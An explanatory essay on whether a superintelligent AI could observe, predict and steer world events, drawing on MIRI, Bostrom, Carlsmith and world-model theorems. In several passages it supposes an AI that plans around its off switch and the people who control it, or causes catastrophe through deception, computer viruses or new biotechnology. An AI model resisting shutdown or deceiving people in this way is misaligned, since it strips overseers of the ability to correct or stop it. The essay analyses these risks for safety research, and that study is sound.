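# Could superintelligent AI understand the world in real time and steer events toward its goals?

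## What is being claimed, and what does the claim rest on?

Superintelligence usually means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built a system that researchers agree qualifies. Some researchers argue that a superintelligence could follow events across the world as they happened, work out what was causing them, predict the results of its own possible actions, and keep acting until the world matched a goal. If they are right, such a system would give enormous power to anyone who directed it, and it would be very hard to stop if it acted against people.

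A superintelligence would outperform every living person at research, negotiation, engineering and almost everything else that people do by thinking, much as a pocket calculator outperforms them at long division. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, uses a slightly stricter definition in its introduction to the subject, *The Problem* (2025), which requires that the AI substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

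Prediction means assigning probabilities to what one will observe. Before looking out of the window, a person may be fairly sure the sky is blue, think grey is possible and rule out black. Looking then shows her how accurate her prediction was. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI use this example in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

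Steering means choosing actions that make a particular outcome more likely. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes visiting an unfamiliar city, where a friend drives him to the airport. At each junction, the friend picks the turn that brings them closer to the airport.

A system's goal, as the term is used here, is the outcome its actions tend to bring about, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, if a thermostat's sensor reads three degrees too low and the owner sets the dial to 20 degrees, the thermostat holds the room at 23. Its goal is then 23 degrees, although nobody chose that temperature.

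### The five steps

For a superintelligence to steer events in the way its proponents describe, five things have to be true of it:

1. It observes enough of the world, and soon enough for the observations to change its next action.
2. It infers causes, so that it can tell what would change if it acted from what merely tends to occur together.
3. It predicts the results of its actions far enough ahead to choose well among them.
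4. It plans and acts better than those who oppose it.
5. It receives feedback: it observes the result of each action and corrects the next one.

A price war between two supermarket chains involves all five steps on a small scale. The managers of one chain need to know what the other charges this week (step 1), whether last month's extra customers came because of their discounts or because of a holiday (step 2), and what a further cut would do to sales and profits over the coming months (step 3). Their rivals are planning too, so a sound plan may still lose to a better one (step 4). When a discount fails, the managers see it in their sales figures within days and can withdraw the discount (step 5).

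A failure at any of steps 1 to 4 limits the value of the others. Perfect observation is of little use to managers who credit the discount with what the holiday did, and a correct account of causes is of little use if they can look only a day ahead. Step 5 lowers the demands on the other four. A driver who can turn back from a closed road does not need to have foreseen the closure. But feedback helps only when the result shows up in time and the mistake can still be corrected, so it does not help a plan whose first error is fatal.

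### Why the goal is a separate question

A system could satisfy all five steps and an observer would still not know what it was steering toward. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to a difference in how one checks prediction and steering. Predictions can all be compared with the same reality, so two systems that start from the same information will make increasingly similar predictions as they improve. Any program that becomes good at forecasting the view from a webcam pointed at the sky will expect blue, grey or black. Researchers can grade such forecasts with a single formula, the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened. They don't use the probability itself as the score because a forecaster would then do best by always claiming certainty.

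Agents that are good at steering do not converge in this way, because their goals may differ. Equally able generals on opposite sides of a war each use their skill to defeat the other. Even judging the skill requires knowing the goal. In an example from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a diner who ends up with pineapple on his pizza has steered well if he likes pineapple and badly if he hates it. The difference matters to engineers because more data and computing power tend to remove a system's prediction errors, but they leave a wrong goal in place and make the system better at reaching it.

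We can ask about prediction and steering separately, but an AI doesn't necessarily need a separate component for each. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that forecasting a physical process well may require designing an experiment, running it, and changing course if, for example, the magnets turn out to be too weak. This takes planning, so a strong predictor already does some steering.

The word "goal" does not imply feelings either. MIRI counts behaviour as goal-oriented when an AI persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, with or without anything like human desire. To find out which outcome that is, *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) suggests that an observer infer the system's preferences and ability from what it has done so far, then test whether the two together predict what happens next. In the discussion below the essay, a reader objected that an observer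 with enough freedom to invent preferences can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of something. Yudkowsky answered that the inference is useful only when it makes some future outcomes more surprising than others. This is a fair answer for a system with a long record, but it helps much less with a new system that nobody has yet watched acting freely.

Because a system's goal is separate from its abilities, the same abilities could lead to catastrophe in two ways. One is misuse, in which people choose the goal and direct an obedient system against other people. The other is loss of control, in which training produces a goal that nobody chose and people can no longer correct or stop the system.

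### From Laplace to Yudkowsky and Soares

The first part of the idea is much older than computers. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse all these data. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to such an intellect, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. Laplace's intellect only predicts events and does not act on them or face an opponent. He introduced it in an essay on probability to show how far human knowledge falls short of it.

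Yudkowsky's 2008 essays shifted the emphasis from knowing about the world to steering it. Some researchers had already defined intelligence by results. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, one of these essays, quotes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Optimization* uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways to arrange that many atoms would make a vehicle of any kind, so the car's designers hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possibilities. Yudkowsky proposes to measure the power of any such process by how small a target it can hit, and he calls a process intelligent when it hits small targets with few resources.

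Another reader raised a difficulty with this idea. He wrote that with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard he might build a motor vehicle, but that on a desert island, with the same mind, he could build a wooden bicycle at best. Yudkowsky agreed and said this was one of his reasons for speaking of "optimization processes" instead of optimizers, since building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as engineers. An AI's power to steer events therefore depends partly on its surroundings and cannot be inferred from its intelligence alone.

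Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the idea more concrete in *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "superpowers" a superintelligence might have, including hacking, social manipulation and technological research. Another, "strategizing", covers forecasting, planning and setting priorities to reach a distant goal, even against intelligent opposition. Joe Carlsmith split this ability in two in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). A system has "agentic planning" if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a world model, which is internal information that lets it work out the results of possible actions. It has "strategic awareness" if that model represents with reasonable accuracy what it would gain from holding power over people and its surroundings. This second condition is narrower than anything in Laplace, because the system needs to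 understand power but may be ignorant of much else. Carlsmith built an argument on these two abilities and gave his own probability for each premise.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares defined intelligence itself as the work of prediction and steering. The mechanism does not matter on their definition, just as rocket motors and hamster wheels both count as engines because they turn another form of energy into motion. The stock market does the work of predicting share prices in the near future, and a chess program does the work of steering on a board. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of their book, calls the definition a sleight of hand that "smuggles their conclusion into the definition of intelligence itself". The complaint is partly right, because if intelligence means success at steering, a vastly more intelligent system steers vastly better by definition,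 which tells us nothing about the world. But the definition leaves open whether anyone can build such a system, and whether more computing power and better training would keep improving steering outside narrow tasks. Those are questions of fact, which the five steps divide up.

### The strong version and the moderate one

Writers who share this vocabulary may be defending quite different claims. The strong claim is that a superintelligence would be nearly omniscient and could reach any outcome it steers toward. The moderate claim is only that it would have a decisive advantage over humans in enough domains. It could be wrong about many things and unable to reach some outcomes, as long as its opponents were wrong more often and could do less.

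Hardly anyone claims that a superintelligence would know everything. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, calls a system "efficient" relative to a group of people if they can neither predict the direction of its errors nor think of a better strategy for its goal than the one it picks. According to the entry, we cannot assume that a superintelligence knows the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but we should not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10 percent too high, since it could follow the same reasoning and correct itself. The errors of large stock markets are roughly this unpredictable over short periods. Nothing known today chooses strategies that people cannot improve on, outside very limited domains. The entry says corporations don't, and their share prices often jump when they finally abandon a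 mistake that outsiders had recognised for years.

Efficiency relative to all of humanity in every domain is a strong assumption, though weaker than omniscience. One reader of the Arbital entry replied that arguments about the dangers of AI seldom need it. He wrote that the systems under discussion are usually "smarter in some ways than humans", and that the safety problem does not change in kind when they become smarter in every way. A respondent in the same thread conceded that writers often assume efficiency when a weaker premise would support their conclusion.

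The other half of the strong version, that any outcome is reachable, has more support. *Steering systems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, first assumes that one could in principle build systems able to rearrange most of the matter in the universe in almost arbitrary ways. It acknowledges that this assumption rests on intuition, drawn from how much humans have already done with biotechnology and nanotechnology and how much more the laws of physics seem to permit. It then argues that a system could be dangerous with much less ability. It suggests that a slightly superhuman system could cause a catastrophe by inventing new biotechnology, writing computer viruses or deceiving people. Others think these strategies require abilities far beyond the human level, and the essay suggests that this disagreement may be the real crux.

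Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about outcomes that is close to the strong version. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, also from the supplement to their book, they write that the smarter such AIs are, the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". Bostrom and Carlsmith argue from the moderate version. Bostrom's central concept is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead over rivals large enough for complete domination of the world. Carlsmith's argument requires only that a system outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion.

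In the comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another LessWrong essay, two readers addressed different versions of the claim. One said that no agent can control events beyond its own ability to predict them. The other answered that one agent may predict a little of what another cannot predict at all. Both can be right. The limit on control counts against the claim that every outcome is reachable, but not against the claim of relative advantage, since a small edge in prediction may be enough against opponents who have none.

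### The Stockfish analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess program Stockfish, which plays far better than any human, to explain in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* how one can be confident of a result without knowing how it will come about. An ordinary player facing Stockfish 17 can easily predict that it will win but not what it will play next, because anyone who could predict its moves would be at least as good at chess as the program. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, Kasparov, the former world champion, told the economist Tyler Cowen that he did not think the best humans still played the machines, calling it "useless because you know the outcome."

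The passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport can predict where the car will end up without predicting the turns. This is unusual, because forecasting an outcome normally requires following the steps that lead to it, such as every collision that determines where the balls on a billiard table come to rest. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky lists what the passenger has to know instead: that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to drive there, and knows the city. If any of these is false, the forecast fails.

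The two halves of the analogy therefore have different support. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof for the first half, that the moves are unpredictable. He argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives. The second half, that the winner is predictable, is an inference from evidence about the player's goal and skill. For Stockfish that evidence is excellent, since anyone can read its source code and play against it. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so there is no comparable evidence about one. The analogy shows what would follow if an AI had a large enough advantage over people in the real world, but it cannot show that any AI will have one.

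A chess program can also skip most of the five steps. Both players see every piece, so step 1 takes no work. The rules are complete and never change, so there are no causes to discover, and the program can work out exactly what position any move will produce. It has one opponent, who waits for his turn. In the real world, much of what matters is hidden, and nobody has a full list of the rules. Thousands of other people are acting at the same time, and an invention or a power cut can change the situation without warning.

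The real world also differs from chess in its starting position. Chess players begin with equal forces, so skill decides the game. Stockfish with only a king cannot beat a beginner who still has a queen, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. People begin with control of nearly all the world's factories, power stations and armies. How much this protects them depends on what they hand over to AI, and *Steering systems* predicts that developers will give an AI as many initial actions as it can use.

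Other differences favour the AI. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* distinguishes "logical" chess, in which the rules are the only laws of physics, from chess between people in a room, where a player can also bribe the opponent, drug him, or move the pieces when he looks away. The real world offers so many such options that no human can search them all or safely rule out any result. Some would look like nonsense even to a person who saw them in advance. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky imagines showing a drawing of an air conditioner to someone from the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand channelling river water past the walls, but would not recognise the drawing as a solution, because he lacks the facts about the world that make an air conditioner work.

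A novice playing chess against a program knows that it won't knock over the pieces, and he can end a lost game by switching the computer off. Stockfish can't plan against this because it considers only chess moves. An AI that plans in the real world would be able to take the switch and the people who control it into account.

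## How does a system turn observations into a chosen outcome?

A system that acts in the real world, unlike a chess program, has to infer its situation from incomplete evidence and revise that view as events unfold. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) presents the usual mathematical description of this, the partially observable Markov decision process. The system cannot see the state of the world directly. It receives an observation, which depends on the state, and takes an action. The state then changes, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the system receives a new observation. One observation may leave the state in doubt, so the system chooses each action based on everything it has observed and done so far. Its rule for choosing is called its policy.

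In the textbook procedure, a system observes, updates its beliefs about the state of the world, predicts the result of each available action, scores those results against its goal, and takes the action whose result scores best. Then it observes again and repeats the process. Real systems often skip or merge some of these steps.

### A dam operator and a flood

A dam operator faces a 20 percent chance that the river will flood on a given day. Releasing water in advance prevents all damage but costs 10 in lost electricity. If he doesn't release water and the river floods, the damage costs 100. An upstream sensor sounds an alarm before 90 percent of floods, but also on 10 percent of the days when no flood is coming.

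The alarm sounds. The operator now needs the probability of a flood given the alarm, which he gets from Bayes' rule:

P(flood | alarm) = P(alarm | flood) × P(flood) / P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given". Out of 1,000 such days, 200 bring a flood, and the sensor sounds on 180 of them. It also sounds on 80 of the 800 days without a flood. That makes 260 alarms, of which 180 are genuine, so an alarm raises the probability of a flood from 0.2 to 180/260, or about 0.69. The river floods on only 20 of the 740 silent days, so silence lowers the probability to about 0.03.

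Next he predicts what each action would lead to. This is easy for him because he already knows what the gates do, whereas a system that had to learn it from old records would need to separate the effect of the gates from everything else that happened on those days. He then scores each action by its expected utility:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action, evidence) × U(outcome)

The sum is over all possible outcomes, and U measures how well each outcome meets his goal. Here each utility is the loss with a minus sign, so the best action has the smallest expected loss.

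| What the operator has observed | Probability of a flood | Expected loss if he releases water | Expected loss if he waits | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | 0.20 | 10 | 20 | Release |
| Alarm | 0.69 | 10 | 69 | Release |
| Silence | 0.03 | 10 | 2.7 | Wait |

Without a sensor, he releases water every time and loses 10. With one, he releases water on 26 percent of days and accepts a small flood risk on the rest, where his expected loss is 2.7. His average loss is therefore 0.26 × 10 + 0.74 × 2.7, or about 4.6. The sensor helps only on days without an alarm, because he would have released water on the other days anyway. With a perfect sensor, he would release water only before real floods, and his average loss would fall to 2. Better information could not reduce it further, so he would need a way to release water that loses less.

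If he has time, he can take another reading before acting. An alarm is nine times as likely before a flood as on an ordinary day, so each alarm multiplies the odds of a flood by nine. The first alarm moves the odds from 1:4 to 9:4, and a second moves them to 81:4, a probability of 0.95. If the second reading is silent, the odds return to 1:4. This assumes that errors in the two readings are independent. If the same floating log set off both alarms, the second adds almost no information.

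The procedure also assumes that he is right about his sensor. Suppose the sensor has silted up and now detects only half of all floods, while he still believes it detects 90 percent. He still waits whenever it gives no signal, so half of all floods now come while he is waiting. His average loss rises to 11.8, which is higher than it would be with no sensor. A system that acts confidently on a wrong model can do more damage than one that accounts for its ignorance.

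Suppose the operator is instead a saboteur whom a rival company will pay 100 if the valley floods. He reads the same sensor and calculates the same 0.69. He can expect to gain 69 by keeping the gates shut, while opening them would gain him nothing and lose 10 in electricity. So he keeps them shut on the same evidence that makes the honest operator open them. When the sensor is silent, both men keep the gates shut, and an inspector who visited only on those days could not tell them apart. The sensor is worthless to the saboteur because neither reading would change what he does. The value of information therefore depends on the goal, even though both men calculate the same probabilities.

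### Why the logarithm rewards honesty

Plans depend on probabilities, so anyone who trains a forecaster needs a way to reward good ones. Suppose a forecaster with no sensor believes that the chance of a dry day is 0.8, and her score is the probability she gave to what happened. An honest report scores 0.8 on dry days and 0.2 on flood days, which averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she instead reports that a dry day is certain, she scores 1 on dry days and 0 on flood days, which averages 0.8, so she does better by exaggerating. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* works through a case with the same numbers, but it gives the honest report's average as 0.64 because it omits the 0.2 × 0.2 term.

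Suppose instead that her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If she believes p and reports q, she expects to score

p × log q + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

The average score is highest when q equals p. With natural logarithms, the honest report of 0.8 averages −0.50. A report of 0.99 averages −0.93 because of the heavy penalty on flood days, and an underconfident report of 0.6 averages −0.59. Reporting complete certainty risks a score of minus infinity.

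Other scoring formulas reward honesty too, but according to the supplement, only the logarithm also gives the same total however the question is divided. A forecaster can predict the flood and the wind as one question with four answers, or predict the flood first and then the wind given whether it floods. The probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add up to the same score. AI developers train predictive models with the logarithmic rule.

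A high score requires knowledge as well as honesty. A forecaster who has the dam's sensor and reports 0.69 after an alarm and 0.03 after silence averages about −0.25, half as far from zero as an equally honest forecaster without the sensor. Because the rule rewards knowledge too, training with it can improve a system's beliefs.

### What the utility theorem does and does not establish

There is no similar formula for grading goals. The main mathematical result on the subject comes from John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who considered an agent choosing between gambles. They assumed that the agent can rank any two gambles and that its rankings never run in a circle. They also assumed that small enough changes in probability do not overturn a clear preference, and that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not reverse their order. Any agent that meets these conditions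 chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

An agent that violates the conditions tends to waste resources. The supplement illustrates this with Aesop's fox, which leaps for some grapes, misses, and declares them sour, letting its failure change its forecast of how they taste. Suppose a rabbit who can jump higher then offers to fetch the grapes for a tiny fee, and the fox refuses out of pride. If the fox wanted the grapes, it has missed a bargain, and if it didn't, it wasted its energy on the leap.

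The honest operator and the saboteur both satisfy the theorem because it does not restrict what the utility function favours, which is why the supplement describes utility as a free parameter. The numbers are also partly arbitrary, since multiplying all utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves every choice unchanged. If the release lowered utility by 20 and the flood lowered it by 200, the operator would still open the gates whenever the probability of a flood exceeded one in ten.

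The theorem does not imply that any actual system meets its conditions, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) says that most current AI systems do not satisfy such strong rationality assumptions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later showed how to derive both beliefs and utilities from an agent's choices, but Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts purely at random. An observer's ability to describe a system as maximising something is therefore no evidence that the system has learned how the world works.

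### Measuring steering in bits

If goals differ this much, one might still hope to measure how well a system reaches whichever goal it has. Yudkowsky's proposal to judge a process by how small a target it can hit has an exact form, which he gave in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all possible outcomes by the system's preferences, find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved, and take the logarithm:

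optimisation power = −log<sub>2</sub>(share of outcomes at least as good)

A system that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes has reached the top quarter, which counts as 2 bits. Hitting a target that makes up a millionth of the possibilities counts as about 20 bits. Each additional bit halves the size of the target.

It is hard to decide what counts as one outcome, and the number of bits depends on that choice. Suppose the honest operator has kept the valley dry, and ignore the downside of the release. An observer who distinguishes only "flood" and "no flood" gives him 1 bit, since he got the better of two outcomes. Another observer distinguishes nine depths of flood from a dry valley and gives him 3.3 bits for the same result. A third weights the outcomes by how likely they were if nobody had touched the gates. The valley had a 0.8 probability of staying dry anyway, so this observer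 gives him 0.3 bits.

The third method is the most sensible, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong review of such proposals, uses it as the basis for Yudkowsky's measure. But the method requires a default, an account of what would have happened without the system, and one commenter on the review argued that finding the right default is the entire problem. Saying that a taco is less likely to turn up in the desert than in Berkeley already requires knowing what makes some results harder to obtain than others.

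Readers of Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* found cases where the measure gives odd results. One commenter compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the digits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Vastly more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the solution at once, and that it would be the harder one for someone testing random strings. He defended the measure as a count of how improbable a result is, but also conceded that it leaves out the effort of the search.

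Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads the next time anyone flips it. The AI vaporises the coin, then encloses a star to power a search for evidence that the coin survived. By this measure, it has exerted barely 1 bit. The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of how much of the world a system disturbs while pursuing a goal.

Using a full utility function instead of a ranking creates new difficulties. In one version considered in the 2023 review, anyone could push a system's score toward zero by adding an imaginary, terrible outcome to the list. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a sequel, shows that no measure can meet all the requirements its predecessor suggested. Yudkowsky himself wrote that nobody will be able to calculate the exact figure for most real problems. We can use bits to compare two operators of the same dam once everyone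 agrees on the outcomes and the default, but not to measure how much better a superintelligence would be than humanity at steering events.

### Does skilled steering require a world model?

The dam operator calculates what his actions will do, but a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without any information about walls, windows or the weather. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour in general could work this way. He held that the world is its own best model, and that a machine that keeps sensing and reacting does not need to represent it. If he was right, a system might steer events skilfully without being able to predict much.

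In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove the claim in the title. In their setting, a system's events and a regulator's responses together determine an outcome. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, −Σ p log p, is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators gives one fixed response to each event in the system. They call this regulator a model of the system in the sense that it maps the system's events to responses.

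The proof starts with a regulator that, for one particular event, sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. This regulator is not among the best, because it could lower the entropy of its outcomes (how spread out they are) by shifting toward whichever of the two is already more common overall. The best regulators may still alternate between responses that lead to the same outcome, but a simpler regulator would do as well with only one of those responses. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that more complicated regulators may do equally well without being models.

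The conclusion is much weaker than the title suggests, because "model" here means only a fixed rule for responding to events. Richens and colleagues object that the rule could assign the same action to every event, as when an operator opens the gates every morning without looking at the river. His outcome never varies, so its entropy is zero and his regulation is perfect by Conant and Ashby's definition. The entropy would also be zero if the dam burst every day. The operator with the sensor loses less than half as much, but he does worse by this standard because his outcomes vary.

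Conant and Ashby distinguished between regulators that respond to errors and regulators that respond to the causes of errors, and this distinction has held up better than their theorem. A cow regulates its temperature in both ways. A centre in its brain generates more heat when its blood cools, but this centre can act only after the temperature has begun to fall. When ice-cold air passes over the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body responds in advance, so its blood temperature rises without falling first, and the brain centre serves as a backup. A regulator that responds only to errors can never remove them all, whereas one that responds to their causes can in principle prevent them. Responding to causes requires some information about what they will lead to, even if that information is built into a reflex.

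### The theorem of 2025

Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result, using a stricter definition of a model. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Together, these probabilities are enough to simulate the environment.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which every state can be reached from every other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the state completely, has at least two actions, and does not choose at random. It must also be competent at a wide range of goals. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a series of steps or else find an engineer and raise the alarm.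 The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent, as a fraction of that agent's success rate. If the best agent would reach a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must reach it at least 72 percent of the time. The same fraction applies to every goal up to depth n.

Given these assumptions, the agent's choices alone reveal each probability P to within a definite error:

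|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.2 and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 101, the estimate of P is within 0.06 of the true value. At depth 10,001, it is within 0.006. Greater depth can make up for poor performance. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but does so on goals up to depth 1,001, the estimate is still within 0.06.

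The recovery method is like inferring a gambler's beliefs from a series of bets. Suppose a sluice gate opens properly 70 percent of the time. The agent is given the goal of trying the gate 100 times and can choose to succeed in one of two ways, by having it open at most r times or by having it open more than r times. A competent agent aims for "more than 50" when r is 50 and "at most 90" when r is 90. It switches when r is near 70, and dividing the value of r at the switch by 100 estimates the probability. A less competent agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. The investigator needs to know only what the agent would choose, so the method would also work on a system whose developer keeps its internal workings secret.

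One can object that the assumptions nearly contain the conclusion, because an agent that always backs the likelier side of such a bet, for every gate and every r, obviously has information about the odds. The paper's experiment partly answers this. Richens and colleagues created random environments with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. But these environments were tiny, and nobody has recovered a model of the real world from an AI in this way.

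The bound is loose for rare events. If P is 0.001, the agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101 reveals it only to within about 0.005, which is five times P. An agent can therefore be competent on average and still badly misjudge how likely a rare disaster is, just as a dam operator may do well for years without knowing how often the main gate jams.

For agents that look only one step ahead, the theorem gives no useful bound, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that none exists. An agent trying to reach a particular state in the next step needs to know only which action is most likely to produce it. It would choose the same action whether the chance of success was 30 percent or 90 percent, as long as the alternatives were worse, so we can't bound that probability by observing its choices. The result therefore does not rule out Brooks's view for such agents. But a system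 that considered only the next step would not be steering events in the sense that worries people about superintelligence.

### Hidden states and random choices

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never randomises, which is often untrue in real situations. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but its result is less precise. For an agent that randomises, the result requires a failure rate below one half. Otherwise the agent could toss a coin whenever it had to choose between two ways to succeed, and its choices would reveal nothing.

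He also proves that the result holds when the agent sees the state only partly, or not at all. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof do not require the agent to find its way around. It can move at random, and with no deadline it will eventually try the relevant action often enough. Its only real decision comes at the start, when it picks the likelier side of the bet. It can reach the goal without knowing it, because the goal refers to the true states and not to what the agent observes. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the true probabilities. He notes that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result fail.

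This extension is therefore less reassuring about real agents than its title suggests. People usually judge an AI by results that they or the AI can observe within a reasonable time. Cifuentes's other improvement applies more easily to real agents. The original proof used goals with an enormous number of ways to succeed, and he shows that goals with only two ways are enough to recover the probabilities, at least for agents that do not randomise.

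### From having a model to being capable

Together these theorems make it unlikely that a system could pursue a wide range of long-term goals in the real world while knowing little about how the world works. They do not imply that the system uses this knowledge to plan. Richens and colleagues prove only that its policy contains the information, as a table of good moves may contain information about a game without calculating anything. They also do not prove that the system knows which things cause which when they change at the same moment, because the same probabilities are usually compatible with either direction of influence.

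The theorems assume an agent that already succeeds and show what it must have learned. They give no reason to think that anyone can build such an agent for the world outside the laboratory. If anything, they make the task look harder, because training a general agent is at least as difficult as learning an accurate model of its surroundings. Richens and colleagues list obstacles to learning such a model in the real world, including its complexity, its unpredictability and the shortage of data. A system that cannot learn the dynamics in advance has to learn them as it acts, and only as fast as the world responds. An operator who wants to know how his valley drains after a record flood must wait for one or rely on a simulation that no one has checked against such a flood.

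## How much of the world could it observe as events happen?

A system that has to learn about the world while acting in it needs live data, meaning observations that arrive soon enough to change its next action. How soon that is depends on the action. A farmer deciding which field to harvest first can use yesterday's satellite picture, but a driver at a junction needs to know what is there now.

Phones, machines and instruments already produce an enormous amount of such data, and different organisations hold different parts of it.

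| Source | What it records | How often | Who holds it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and calls | Text, sound, and who contacted whom | As people send them | Phone companies and online platforms, or only the users' own devices if the encryption is end to end | Conversations in person |
| Card and bank payments | Amount, time, payer and payee | Within seconds | Banks and card networks | Cash, and usually what the buyer got and why |
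| Satellites | Images of land, sea and cloud | Every ten minutes for some weather satellites, about once a day for detailed images of most land | Governments and private firms | Anything indoors, and the ground under cloud unless the satellite uses radar |
| Cameras | Video of one place | Continuously | Shops, households, police, transport authorities | Anything out of frame, and what people intend |
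| Phones | Location, movement and use of apps | Every few seconds or minutes | Phone companies, Apple, Google, app developers, data brokers | An owner who leaves the phone at home |
| Industrial sensors | Temperature, pressure, flow, voltage | From many times a second to once an hour | Factories and utilities | Whatever the designers did not think to measure |

Suppose a fire breaks out in a small factory at night. Temperature sensors register it within seconds, and the night shift's phones leave the building a minute later. A satellite may photograph the smoke in the morning, and payments to the factory's suppliers stop over the following weeks. An AI with access to all four sources would detect the fire almost at once and infer from the workers' departure that the sensors were not faulty. An AI with only public information would have to wait until somebody reported the fire.

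Usually, separate organisations hold these four records under different contracts and laws, and nothing in the records links a sensor to the phones near it. Much of the data never leaves the place where it was collected. For example, a shop's camera often saves to a recorder in a back room, which overwrites the footage after a few weeks.

### What would it cost to read everything people say?

Even with access, a system would need to process the data it received. We can gauge the scale of that task by estimating how much computation it would take to read every word people speak in a day.

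The world has about 8 billion people. The best evidence on how much they talk comes from studies in which volunteers carried recorders that switched on at random intervals. *Are Women Really (Not) More Talkative Than Men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025) pooled 22 samples with 2,197 participants and found that men spoke an average of 11,950 words a day and women 13,349. The average fell from about 16,000 to about 13,000 between 2005 and 2018, according to *Do women talk more than men?* (Blue, 2025), a University of Arizona news article. The participants came from only four countries, so applying these figures to the whole world is a guess. The figures may also be too high for today. *New paper* (2026), a notice from the University of Missouri–Kansas City, reports that the daily count fell by 338 words each year up to 2019, and Fortune (2026) gives the latest estimate from the same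 research as 12,792 words a day.

AI companies charge by the token, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines as the smallest unit of text that a model recognises, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. English averages about 1.3 tokens per word because models split longer words, and many other languages need more. In September 2026 OpenAI charged 10 cents for every million tokens read by GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its GPT-6 models. The estimate is then:

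8 billion people × 13,000 words × 1.3 tokens ≈ 135 trillion tokens a day

135 trillion tokens × $0.10 per million ≈ $13.5 million a day

At 16,000 words per person, the cost is $16.6 million a day. Reading everything people say would therefore cost around $15 million a day, or $5 billion to $6 billion a year, which many governments could afford. The price is falling. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by roughly 80 percent to 20 cents per million tokens, three weeks after launching it, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). GPT-6 Luna costs half that.

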